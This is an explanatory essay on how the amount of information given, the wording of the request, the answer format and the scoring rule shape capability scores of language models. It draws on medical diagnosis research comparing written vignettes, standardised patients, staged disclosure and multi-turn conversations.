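# How task framing and information completeness distort capability evaluations of language models

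## What a capability score depends on

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the test is usually a set of problems with known answers, and the result is usually a percentage. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and governments have begun to consider them when judging whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The score depends partly on the model, but also on how much of each problem the tester discloses, how the tester words the request, what form the answer must take and how it is marked. Medical diagnosis is useful for studying these effects because a tester can present the same patient's case all at once, release it in steps, or require the model to ask for the details.

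In an invented case, a 46-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with chest pain that sharpens when she breathes in. She took a long flight four days ago, her left calf is swollen, her blood oxygen is low, and a scan shows a clot in a lung artery (a pulmonary embolism).

A tester could give the model the full record of a patient with a pulmonary embolism, including the scan report, and ask which of five diagnoses is correct. This mostly tests reading. The tester could instead share only what the patient told the front desk, that she can't catch her breath, and ask what is wrong. No doctor could confidently diagnose the embolism from that alone. The sensible response is a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain her symptoms so far (asthma, pneumonia, heart failure, a clot, a panic attack), or a triage decision, a judgment of how urgently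 she needs care. The tester could also have someone play the patient and let the model ask the questions, in which case her swollen calf may never come up unless the model asks about her legs.

The word "diagnosis" covers different tasks. The version with the full record is usually a vignette, a short written case for which somebody has already selected the relevant facts. In a hospital, selecting those facts is a large part of making a diagnosis.

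A model's score on real patient records can depend heavily on the question it is asked. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) built the *ER-Reason* test from 25,174 emergency-department notes on 3,437 patients, partly because they were dissatisfied with vignettes. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, matched the hospital's five-level urgency rating in about 61% of cases and the exact billing code of the final diagnosis in about 30%. Because matching the exact code is a strict standard, the researchers also checked whether each answer fell into the correct one of 530 broader clinical categories. It would be odd to treat any one of these measures as the model's ability in emergency medicine.

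### The parts of a score

Written out, a score is the share of cases in which the model's response passes the scoring rule:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{pass}(y_k),\qquad y_k=\text{model}(\text{case}_k;\ \text{information, request, format, help})$$

$y_k$ is the response to case $k$, and "pass" is the scoring rule, which scores a response 1 or 0, though some rules give partial credit. Information means the facts the tester supplies. The request includes the wording, the stated purpose and who is supposedly asking. Format is the form the answer must take, such as a letter or a free paragraph. Help covers anything else the tester allows, such as web search, extra reasoning time or a human partner. Request and format make up the task framing. Solving the problem requires certain facts, and information completeness is the share of them that the model has at the start.

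Offering answer options can raise a model's score through arithmetic alone. Suppose a model can name the right disease without options in 60 cases out of 100 and guesses blindly in the other 40. With five options per case, its expected score is 60 + 40/5 = 68, though it knows no more about disease. The score also depends on the answer key. When two emergency physicians working on ER-Reason independently rated, on a five-point scale, how far each new finding should raise or lower the likelihood of a diagnosis, they chose the same point only 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled the disagreements, and the models were scored against the resulting ratings.

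A model's *performance* is what it does under one particular set of conditions. Its *capability* is what it can do under some stated set of conditions, whether or not a given test brings it out. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, reasoning time or further training (though further training, strictly, produces a different model). *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) points out that a prompt that draws out a capability shows that the model has it, but when a prompt fails, a different one might still have worked.

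The word "stated" matters in the definition of capability because almost any model can diagnose the embolism under *some* conditions, for instance if the prompt contains the answer. How informative a capability claim is therefore depends on the conditions attached to it.

Psychologists have long had a simple model of test scores, classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Repeat the test often enough and the errors cancel. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that this fails for AI systems, whose errors shift systematically with the set-up. They write the score on item $i$ as

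$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+r(h)+g(c)+\dots+\epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the underlying ability on that item, $s(x_i)$ is the shift that comes from phrasing, $r(h)$ the shift from settings such as the degree of randomness in the model's output, $g(c)$ the shift from context such as standing instructions, and $\epsilon_i$ the random remainder. The trouble is that a typical benchmark has one phrasing per question, all written by the same people or the same pipeline. The phrasing shifts therefore need not cancel, and nobody can separate them from $\theta_i$. Testers can generate many phrasings and average over them, which helps, but only to the extent that the invented phrasings resemble the ones real users would write.

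Missing information is harder to average away than differences in wording. Two wordings of a question have the same right answer, so the difference between them can reasonably be treated as noise. But the best possible answer changes when the case leaves out the scan, the calf and the flight. Even a perfect diagnostician would score below 100% on the front-desk version if the scoring rule required the single correct disease. A low score on that version can reflect the model or the limit set by the missing information, and a reader can't tell which from the percentage alone.

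One way to separate these is to vary the supplied facts. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines three success rates for any task that depends on earlier steps: the rate when the model works unaided, the rate when the tester supplies correct answers to those steps, and the rate when the tester supplies false ones. For the woman with the embolism, the earlier step might be reading the scan. A model that fails unaided but succeeds when given a correct reading has trouble reading scans, and probably little trouble inferring the diagnosis from the clot.

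### Inflated or deflated relative to what

Nobody runs a test out of interest in the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, puts it as a matter of prediction: whoever declares a system fit for a purpose is forecasting how it will do outside the evaluation. The conditions that the forecast is about are the *target conditions*, those of real use or misuse. A score is inflated or deflated by the difference

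$$\Delta=\text{score}_{\text{test}}-\text{score}_{\text{target}}$$

with a positive $\Delta$ meaning inflation and a negative one deflation.

A hypothetical model scores 90% when it gets full records and five answer options, and 55% when it has to question the patient. If the target is a hospital doctor who has finished the work-up and wants a second opinion on a shortlist, the 90% is about right and the 55% is 35 points too low. If the target is a worried person typing at home, the 90% is 35 points too high. Calling a test "too easy" or "unfair" therefore has no definite meaning unless the target is named. The same is true of comparisons between studies, such as the two from April 2026 that reached opposite conclusions about models and diagnosis.

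How to treat inconsistent answers also depends on the target of the evaluation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) put questions to models in several paraphrases and compared the share answered correctly on at least one paraphrase with the share answered correctly on all of them. Accuracy on the original wording fell in between, close to the average over paraphrases. A patient who asks once needs the model to be right however they word the question, so the share correct on all paraphrases is the relevant figure. A determined attacker can keep rephrasing, so the share correct on at least one paraphrase is more relevant, provided the attacker can recognise the right answer. An ordinary single-prompt score then understates what the attacker can get from the model, and a developer relying on it could wrongly conclude that the model is below a dangerous-capability threshold.

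A separate question is the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Burden gives the example of giving a dog a written intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores zero largely because it can't read, so the score is a poor guide to canine intelligence.

### Competence, performance and the demands of the test

The dog example illustrates an old distinction in cognitive science, which Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in 1965. *Competence* is the knowledge a speaker has, and *performance* is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, using examples from infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as if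 they didn't understand gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that their clumsiness had hidden an understanding of falling. Removing a constraint can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone recommends making comparisons "species-fair", which means adjusting for such constraints before drawing conclusions about underlying competence.

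Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the argument about whether models "know" anything. They also stress that performance can mislead about competence in both directions, as when a student passes without competence by cheating or fails despite having it because of anxiety. They argue that researchers studying language models guard carefully against mistaking success for competence but rarely against mistaking failure for a lack of it.

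The most direct evidence on the second mistake comes from Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary demand is a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas putting the same sums in a story adds an auxiliary demand for reading. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), measuring each ability in two ways. For reasoning problems, they either had the model write out its answer or compared the probabilities it assigned to the listed answers. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences.

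The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The shrinkage was statistically significant in three of the four domains, the exception being trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier in the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. However, the Pythia models mostly didn't fit the pattern, each grammar and word-prediction question had only one prompt wording, and all these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026. If the gap keeps shrinking as models grow, today's best models should lose little to a demand as light as "respond with 1 or 2", but that doesn't mean they lose little to heavier ones.

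Choosing an answer from a list can be harder for a model than producing one. Hu and Frank cite other researchers who found this, and suggest that deliberately confusing wrong options may explain it. Limits on computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf point to models that fail a problem when they must answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.

This depends on deciding which demands are auxiliary, and people disagree. One group reported that language models match or beat the average person at letter-string analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool, and that counting isn't analogy.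 Millière and Rathkopf side more with the reply. But people also have to keep track of positions in a shuffled alphabet, and it is unclear how many failures can be blamed on auxiliary demands before a claim of competence stops being credible.

In a similar dispute over grammar, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three models to judge sentences explicitly and found that they performed almost at chance. Hu and colleagues instead compared sentence probabilities and found that models agreed with people on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024) that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. Unequal treatment can also make models look worse. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison on nested sentences in which the human participants had received training and feedback but the models had not. When the prompt included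 a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

In medical evaluations, the dispute is over whether asking questions is part of diagnosis. If "diagnosis" means getting from facts to a disease, a conversation with the patient adds an auxiliary demand and deflates the score. If it means what a doctor does with someone who has just walked in, asking questions is central, and a vignette that leaves it out inflates the score. More data won't settle which meaning to use, so evaluators have to choose based on the target conditions.

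### Whether there is an ability behind the scores

A sceptic could argue that a model has no ability apart from what it does under specified conditions. This is a form of operationalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard that doctrine as extreme and outmoded. Its classic statement comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For Bridgman, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light were strictly two concepts. On that view, the embolism case yields three abilities with three scores, and it is a mistake to ask which score is the true one.

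Milder versions of it are popular in AI research. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) proposes dropping talk of hidden intelligence and reporting how broadly and consistently a model performs. These approaches are attractive because anyone who believes in a hidden competence can blame each failure on the prompt, the format or the lack of a tool, and then no result could count against the belief.

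Burden replies that science relies on many things nobody observes directly, such as gravity, and that such a construct is justified when it predicts new results. If a model solves 80% of a set of mazes, we can conclude little without knowing how hard the mazes were. An estimate of the largest maze it can reliably solve can help predict how it will do on a different set. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it means that we have to check whether a general "diagnostic ability" exists rather than assume it.

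Bridgman allowed two measuring operations to share a name if they gave the same numbers over the range where both could be used. Evaluators can make the same comparison in clinical tests by presenting a model with the same patients as finished records and as people to question, then checking whether success on the records predicts success in the conversations. If it does, a score on the records can stand in for a score in the conversations; otherwise, the evaluator has measured two capabilities and needs to report both.

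## What medical research learned about written cases and real patients

Medical researchers have made comparisons of this kind on human clinicians for decades, partly to improve training and partly to find a cheap way to check the quality of care. *Information Gathering and Integration as Sources of Error in Diagnostic Decision Making* (Gruppen, Wolf and Billi, 1991) describes two experiments on physicians. In one condition, the physicians chose a limited amount of information and diagnosed from it. In the other, they received all the information and only had to combine it into a diagnosis.

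Their diagnoses largely agreed with what a formal calculation gave for the same data. The trouble lay in choosing the data. For two competing diseases $A$ and $B$ and a finding $f$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid f)}{P(B\mid f)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(f\mid A)}{P(f\mid B)}$$

and the last fraction measures how much the finding is worth. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of people with a pulmonary embolism are short of breath, and so are 80% of people with pneumonia. The fraction is 1, so breathlessness does nothing to separate the two. If 40% of embolism patients have a swollen calf but only 4% of pneumonia patients do, the fraction is 10, and one look at the leg multiplies the odds of an embolism by ten. A doctor who suspects an embolism, asks about breathlessness and feels confirmed has made what psychologists call a pseudodiagnostic judgment. Gruppen and colleagues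 concluded that physicians have difficulty recognising which findings are informative. The physicians were also more confident that they had selected the right information when they only had to integrate it, so reading complete files may give doctors too high an opinion of their own questioning.

In *Teaching Diagnostic Skills* (2000), a study from Geneva, Nendaz, Raetzo and colleagues measured the difference. They gave 42 medical students, 53 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 60 general internists one of two real cases. In the first, a 26-year-old man is coughing up blood. Some participants read a full vignette, which adds, among other things, that he has lost 10 kilograms, that his testicles are moderately asymmetrical and that an X-ray shows nodules in both lungs. The diagnosis is testicular cancer that has spread. Other participants read only that he was coughing up blood,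 then wrote down requests for history, examinations or tests, one at a time, and an investigator answered each from the patient's chart.

Of the people who read a vignette, 72% made the correct diagnosis, compared with 44% of those who started from the patient's complaint. The rate fell from 36% to 10% among students, from 81% to 47% among residents, and from 100% to 59% among internists.

The people who started from the complaint collected 19 findings on average about the man coughing blood, more than the 12 in the vignette, but their findings included only about seven of those 12. In the second case, a young woman whose cough came from chronic sinusitis, they obtained on average 2.4 of the five findings that independent doctors had marked as critical. Across both cases, people who reached the right diagnosis had obtained more of the critical findings than people who didn't (2.9 against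 2.0).

The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because there were only two cases and the scoring differed between the formats. Participants who started from the complaint got no credit if they stopped without a final diagnosis. Some internists did stop early, writing that they would admit the man to hospital once they knew the state of his lungs. That is a sensible decision for a general internist, so the 59% probably understates how well they could diagnose.

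### Noticing, obtaining and acting

Before a patient gets the right treatment, a clinician has to notice what information matters, obtain it and act on it. For the woman with the embolism, the clinician has to realise that her legs are relevant to her chest complaint, then examine the calf, get a clear answer about the flight, have the scan done and start treatment. If a vignette lists the swollen calf and the task is to give a diagnosis, a correct answer may not show whether the clinician would have done any of this.

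The Geneva experiment mostly tested whether participants noticed what they needed to know, because they could obtain information just by asking the investigator, who wrote down the answer. When they failed, it was because they had not asked. *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, which tracked the information students selected and how they reasoned about it, traces such omissions to several causes. A student may not know which test would settle the question, may not see that it matters for this patient, or may never have considered the disease. One case, an inflammation of the heart muscle, could not be solved without the heart ultrasound. A student who never thought of heart inflammation made a reasoning error that shows up as missing data. Gathering information is therefore harder to separate from integrating it than the 1991 experiments suggest, since a doctor needs some idea of what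 is wrong to ask a good question.

Shimkhada, Solon and colleagues (2016), in *Misdiagnosis of obstetrical cases and the clinical and cost consequences to patients*, tried to count errors in gathering information separately from errors in synthesizing it. They gave three simulated cases of childbirth complications to 103 birth attendants, 94 of them midwives, in Quezon City in the Philippines. The attendants missed the diagnosis about 30% of the time. Errors of gathering were associated with 1.9 times the odds of a misdiagnosis and errors of synthesis with 2.2 times, but the margins of uncertainty are too wide to rank them. The classification is also debatable, because the researchers counted failing to order a blood count, or to ask how much earlier babies had weighed, as errors of synthesis when both could reasonably be classed as errors of gathering.

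### Written cases against actors

To test whether a written case predicts what a doctor does with a patient, researchers need a patient whose illness they already know. They use standardised patients, trained actors who turn up unannounced with a fixed story and afterwards report what the doctor did. Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, sent actors with eight cases to 20 physicians at two US veterans' medical centres. The same physicians also answered written vignettes of the same cases, and the researchers scored the medical records of the actors' visits. Each score was the percentage of criteria from guidelines and expert panels that the physician met.

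The physicians scored 76.2% with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% when judged by their medical records. If the goal is to measure practice, the vignettes understated the score by about five points and the records by nearly eleven. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004) reported a larger repeat of the study with 116 physicians, in which vignette scores were again closer than medical record scores to the scores with actors.

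These results support the use of open-ended vignettes. In the method Shimkhada and colleagues describe, the clinician takes a history, chooses examinations and orders tests before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The Geneva vignettes supplied the history, examination findings and test results, so the evidence that interactive written cases track practice doesn't show that finished summaries like these do.

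Similar averages also don't mean that a test picks out the right individuals. For *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2022) sent actors posing as patients to clinicians in seven Chinese cities, then gave the same clinicians the same cases on a screen at least a week later. This produced 146 matched pairs from 80 clinicians. Agreement on the diagnosis was 0.32, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For laboratory tests and imaging, agreement on the overall score was about zero, so a clinician's score on the screen did not predict their score with the actor.

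The design of the screen probably explains some of this. The program listed every possible physical examination, and clinicians chose 34% of the necessary ones on the screen, compared with 11% with the actor. It also listed some common laboratory tests, and clinicians chose 57% of the necessary ones on the screen, compared with 18% with the actor. But to take a medical history, clinicians had to type keywords to find each question, and they covered less on the screen (13%) than in person (19%). People see things on a menu that they might not have thought of, and clicking on an examination takes less effort than doing it. Only 80 of the 268 clinicians whom the actors visited agreed to the screen test, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

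### The know-do gap

A vignette can fail to show how clinicians would treat a real patient, even when it makes them ask for every fact. In *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015) studied 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, four-fifths of whom had no medical degree. In the diarrhoea vignette, one interviewer described a father seeking help for a two-year-old son with loose stools, and a second read out scripted answers to the practitioner's questions. Actors playing such a father also visited 178 of the practitioners unannounced, while the other 162 saw a father whose child had pneumonia. The right treatment for the diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, a cheap and common remedy that prevents dehydration, without unnecessary drugs.

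| What practitioners did about diarrhoea | In the vignette | With the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment: rehydration salts and no unnecessary or harmful drugs | 3.5% | 0% |
| Rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Potentially harmful drugs and no rehydration salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Asked how often the child passed stools | 46.2% | 29.8% |

The size of the gap depends on the scoring rule. Performance fell from 3.5% to zero under the strict rule, which looks like a small change among people who did badly throughout. It fell by 55 percentage points under the looser rule, which gives credit for the salts whatever else came with them. The looser rule is more informative here because it shows that most practitioners knew about the salts but didn't give them.

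For pneumonia, by contrast, practitioners chose the correct drugs more often for actors (13.0%) than in vignettes (8.8%), although the researchers could not observe whether they also made the hospital referral the child needed.

Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024), in *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, studied why more than 2,000 providers in Bihar and Karnataka underprescribed oral rehydration salts. Providers prescribed or dispensed the salts in 28% of visits when the actor playing the child's father expressed no preference, and in 55% when he said he wanted them. Providers believed that only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, but in household surveys patients named them as their favourite treatment. The researchers estimated that this mistake accounts for 42% of the underprescribing, compared with 6% for lack of stock and 5% for the profit on other drugs. A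 vignette doesn't test for this mistake, because it includes no father who might want antibiotics.

The gap appears in tuberculosis as well as diarrhoea. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes studies in which providers saw an actor portraying a classic case of tuberculosis and some weeks later answered a vignette with the same script. They called for a chest X-ray or sputum test more often in the vignette than with the actor, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi.

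Results from real consultations in Africa are more mixed. In *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,212 visits observed between 2013 and 2015 in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. About 77% of providers recommended rehydration fluids in a vignette, but only 51% of the children diagnosed with dehydration got them. But in 5% to 23% of cases, depending on the country and disease, the provider treated the child correctly after getting the vignette wrong. Some providers may recognise an illness better in person than from a description, and some may give antibiotics to nearly everyone.

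The vignettes also differed by country. In Congo, the interviewer read out possible treatments, and 95% of providers chose fluids for dehydration. In Nigeria, providers had to name the treatment unprompted, and 64% named fluids. The list may not explain the whole difference, because the staff also differed and the two countries scored almost the same on malaria (84% and 86%).

### The case for vignettes, and the reply

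Researchers who use vignettes know about these problems but have good reasons to continue. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* points out that vignettes are cheap and quick to score, and that they present every doctor with the same patient. In real practice, a doctor can look worse than a colleague simply for seeing sicker patients. Vignettes also work for illnesses so rare that waiting to observe a case would be impractical.

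Some evidence suggests that performance on written cases also predicts harm to patients. Shimkhada and colleagues found that birth attendants who misdiagnosed the simulated cases had about three times the odds of having had a patient with complications. The study included only 33 such patients, and it was co-written by John Peabody, who led the validation study of 2000, so an independent replication would be useful.

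*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* describes vignettes as a valid measure of what providers know but a much less effective measure of what they do. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, and the evidence from Bihar makes it hard to disagree.

Actors can't fake a pregnancy or a broken leg, and researchers have not yet validated the use of actors for repeated visits to the same doctor. Actors also learn to tell their story clearly, which many real patients can't do, so doctors can often get the facts more easily from an actor than from a real patient. Training actors is expensive, but each later visit costs fairly little, and Kwan and colleagues say a large enough study can cost no more than the alternatives.

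### What a human baseline has to match

Doctors' scores are comparable to a language model's only if the doctors were tested in the same format. Suppose a model diagnosed 80% of cases like those used in Geneva from complete vignettes. It would be 21 points ahead of the internists who started from the chief complaint and 20 points behind the internists who read the vignettes. Only the second comparison is fair, because those internists had the same information as the model. A model that has to ask for its information should be compared with doctors who also had to ask.

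The same goes for treatment. Practitioners in Bihar, most of whom had no medical degree, recommended rehydration salts in 72% of written cases, but only 17% gave them to an actor posing as a patient. A model that recommended the salts in 72% of written cases would match the practitioners on the same test, but would look four times as good if compared with the 17%.

Testing doctors and models in the same format is necessary, but it may not be enough. Nendaz and colleagues note that doctors in their written exchange could not see the patient, which normally helps them make a diagnosis. This doesn't disadvantage a model that only reads text, so an identical written test can still underestimate the doctors' ability.

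## How releasing a case in stages changes the score

The doctors in Geneva either read a finished case or had to ask for almost everything. Staged disclosure is a middle option in which the tester releases the facts in fixed steps and asks for a diagnosis at each one. The tester might first describe the woman with the embolism as a breathless traveller with chest pain, then add her blood oxygen and the state of her calf, and finally her scan. The model doesn't have to decide what to ask, so the test shows how the score changes as facts arrive without measuring information gathering. The score usually rises, partly for reasons unrelated to the model.

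### The best score anyone could get

Suppose everyone who comes to a clinic with a certain complaint has one of three diseases: 50% have disease A, 30% have B and 20% have C. A diagnostician who knows only the complaint, however skilled, can do no better than to answer A every time and be right half the time.

Now the tester also reveals whether the patient has a certain finding, which occurs in 20% of people with A, 70% of people with B and 30% of people with C. Out of 100 patients:

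| | Have A | Have B | Have C | Best answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 10 | 21 | 6 | B | 21 |
| Finding absent | 40 | 9 | 14 | A | 40 |

The best possible score is now 61%. If the tester then adds a test that settles the matter, it becomes 100%. In general, the ceiling at a given stage is

$$\text{ceiling}=\sum_{x}\max_{d}P(d,x)$$

where $x$ runs over everything the tester might have revealed by then and $d$ over the possible diagnoses. New facts can't lower the ceiling, because a diagnostician can always ignore them and repeat the earlier answer.

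Suppose a model scores 48%, 58% and 90% at the three stages. Its accuracy nearly doubles, but its share of the attainable score falls from 96% at the first stage (48 out of 50) to 95% at the second and 90% at the third. The model falls furthest short of the attainable score when it has the full record, though judging by raw accuracy alone, it would seem to struggle with sparse information and do well with a full record.

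The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. If the model may name two diseases and gets credit when either is right, the ceiling is 80% at the first stage and 85% at the second. If it may name three, the ceiling is already 100% at the first stage, when the tester has revealed only the complaint. A curve for how often the list includes the correct diagnosis therefore tends to start higher and look flatter than a curve for the single best diagnosis, even for the same model on the same patients.

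With real patients, nobody knows the probabilities that go into the formula. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies a weaker check to statistical models that estimate a patient's risk. Coherent estimates can go up or down for individual patients as facts arrive, but they shouldn't drift in one direction on average. In the example, the probability of A rises from 50% to about 63% when the finding is absent and falls to 27% when it is present, and the weighted average is still 50%. One early-stage model in the paper had only vital signs and put nearly everyone above the risk threshold. Demographic facts then lowered the estimates for lower-risk patients. Drift of that kind is a sign that the early stage lacked some important type of information, but it can't be used to work out what the ceiling was.

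### The measured curves

Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, tested 22 models on 104 complex cases adapted from the Clinical Problem Solvers' teaching rounds, releasing the information in three stages. The first stage gave the patient's complaint, history, vital signs and physical examination. The second added basic blood tests and first-line imaging such as a chest X-ray, and the third added specialised tests and advanced imaging. The best model at the first stage, Claude 3 Opus, named the right diagnosis in 42.2% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led at the second stage with 55.9% and at the third with 83.3%.

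How good is 42.2%? If the ceiling at that stage was 45%, it is close to perfect, and the model's weak point is the third stage, where it missed one case in six with nearly everything in front of it. If the ceiling was 80%, the weak point is the first stage. The researchers arranged the cases so that the facts available at the end would support the true diagnosis, which should put the last ceiling fairly near 100%, but they had no estimate for the earlier ones and no doctors took the same test. The 42.2% does suggest that the ceiling was at least about that high, provided the models didn't recognise the cases. (Dinc and colleagues rewrote them to make recognition less likely.)

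The same study included 60 common cases, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 98.3% before seeing any test results and 100% afterwards. Releasing a case in stages makes little difference to the score if the history and examination already reveal the answer.

One case shows why an early correct answer can be hard to interpret. An 81-year-old man from the suburbs had a high fever and an altered mental state, and several models correctly diagnosed West Nile virus at the first stage. The researchers praised them for connecting the suburbs with mosquitoes. The praise may be deserved, but most feverish, confused old men have something more common, and a doctor who always guessed West Nile first would usually be wrong. The 104 cases came from a collection of uncommon conditions and atypical presentations, so guessing rare diagnoses may work better in this test than it would in an emergency department.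 The ceiling also depends on this mix of patients.

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) compared a common disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), with a rare one, relapsing polychondritis, in which the immune system attacks cartilage and other tissues. Four models each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses from the history, then a final diagnosis once they had the examination and test results. The table gives the number of cases, out of 28 for each disease, in which the model's first choice was right.

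| Model | COPD, history only | COPD, all facts | Polychondritis, history only | Polychondritis, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 26 | 9 | 20 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 23 | 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 8 |

The COPD scores had almost no room to rise. The polychondritis scores rose a lot, and DeepSeek's gain did not come only from reordering its initial top three guesses. Those guesses included the right disease in only 12 cases, so at least eight of its 20 correct final diagnoses were not among them.

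The cases were complete by the end, so missing facts don't explain the errors that remained. The researchers found 61 mistakes in the 55 failed polychondritis diagnoses. In 21 of them, the largest group, the model ignored negative evidence, such as a test result that ruled something out. In nine, the model noticed clues to the rare disease but still chose a common one. The cases excluded patients with other major illnesses. Each model attempted each case only once, so a difference of one or two cases means little.

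Adding information to a case doesn't always raise a model's score. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on records from 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease whose diagnosis a pathologist had confirmed after surgery. The first version of each case gave basic patient details and the radiologist's written description of the scan. The second added the complaint or clinical history, and the third added laboratory results. In the liver cases, accuracy rose from 64–68% to 72–76%, depending on the model. But GPT-4o got 68 of the 92 lung cases right with the first version, 64 with the second and 66 with the third. None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

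This result is compatible with the complex cases, where advanced imaging came last and scores jumped. Here the imaging came first, already described by a specialist, and the patient's complaint added little. How much a fact raises the score depends on what the model already has, so the steepness of a staged curve depends partly on the order the tester chose.

### Removing one kind of finding at a time

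Masking experiments deal with the problem of order by removing one category of facts from the complete case. In *MedClarify* (2026), Wong, Heesen and colleagues did this with 469 cases from three collections, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without the laboratory results, 16.6 without the imaging results, 7.2 without the symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

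These results don't establish a general ranking of what matters in diagnosis. Of the 469 cases, 170 came from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a quiz built around pictures, and most of the rest came from exam-style questions, whose writers often put the deciding clue in a test result. Cases from a family doctor's practice could easily give a different order.

The losses from removing each of the four categories separately sum to about 51 points, but removing all of them together lowered the score by only about 29. If a case can't be solved without both the blood test and the scan, the model fails it when either one is missing, so the case is counted in both losses. Removing findings separately can also understate their importance. If two findings point to the same disease, removing either one may not lower the score, and a tester who removes them one at a time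 could conclude that neither matters.

The accuracy lost to masking also combines the effect of missing information with the model's own shortcomings, which the ceiling separates. Even a perfect diagnostician would lose accuracy without the laboratory results, and a model that lost none might have memorised the case. Attributing some of the 19.8-point loss to the model would require showing that doctors or another model lose less on the same masked cases.

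### The same facts over several turns

So far the score has fallen because the model lacked facts. It can also fall when the model ends up with every fact but receives them over several messages. Let $C$ be the ceiling at some stage, $F$ the model's score when all the facts so far arrive in one message, and $V$ its score when they arrive bit by bit in a continuing conversation. The distance from a perfect score then splits into three parts:

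$$100-V=(100-C)+(C-F)+(F-V)$$

In the invented clinic, the second-stage ceiling was 61 and the model scored 58. If it scored 50 in a continuing conversation, 39 of the 50 lost points would come from missing facts, 3 from poor use of the facts and 8 from how the facts were delivered. Zhang and colleagues restarted the chat for each model to limit interference from memory, but delivery could still have affected their results if one chat held several versions of the same case. Wang and colleagues continued one conversation from stage to stage, so delivery may have affected their results too.

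*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the main experiment on delivering information in stages. It used six kinds of non-medical task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school arithmetic, describing tables and summarising documents. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. The first message only asks how long Jay needs to get ready, and the last mentions the melting. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

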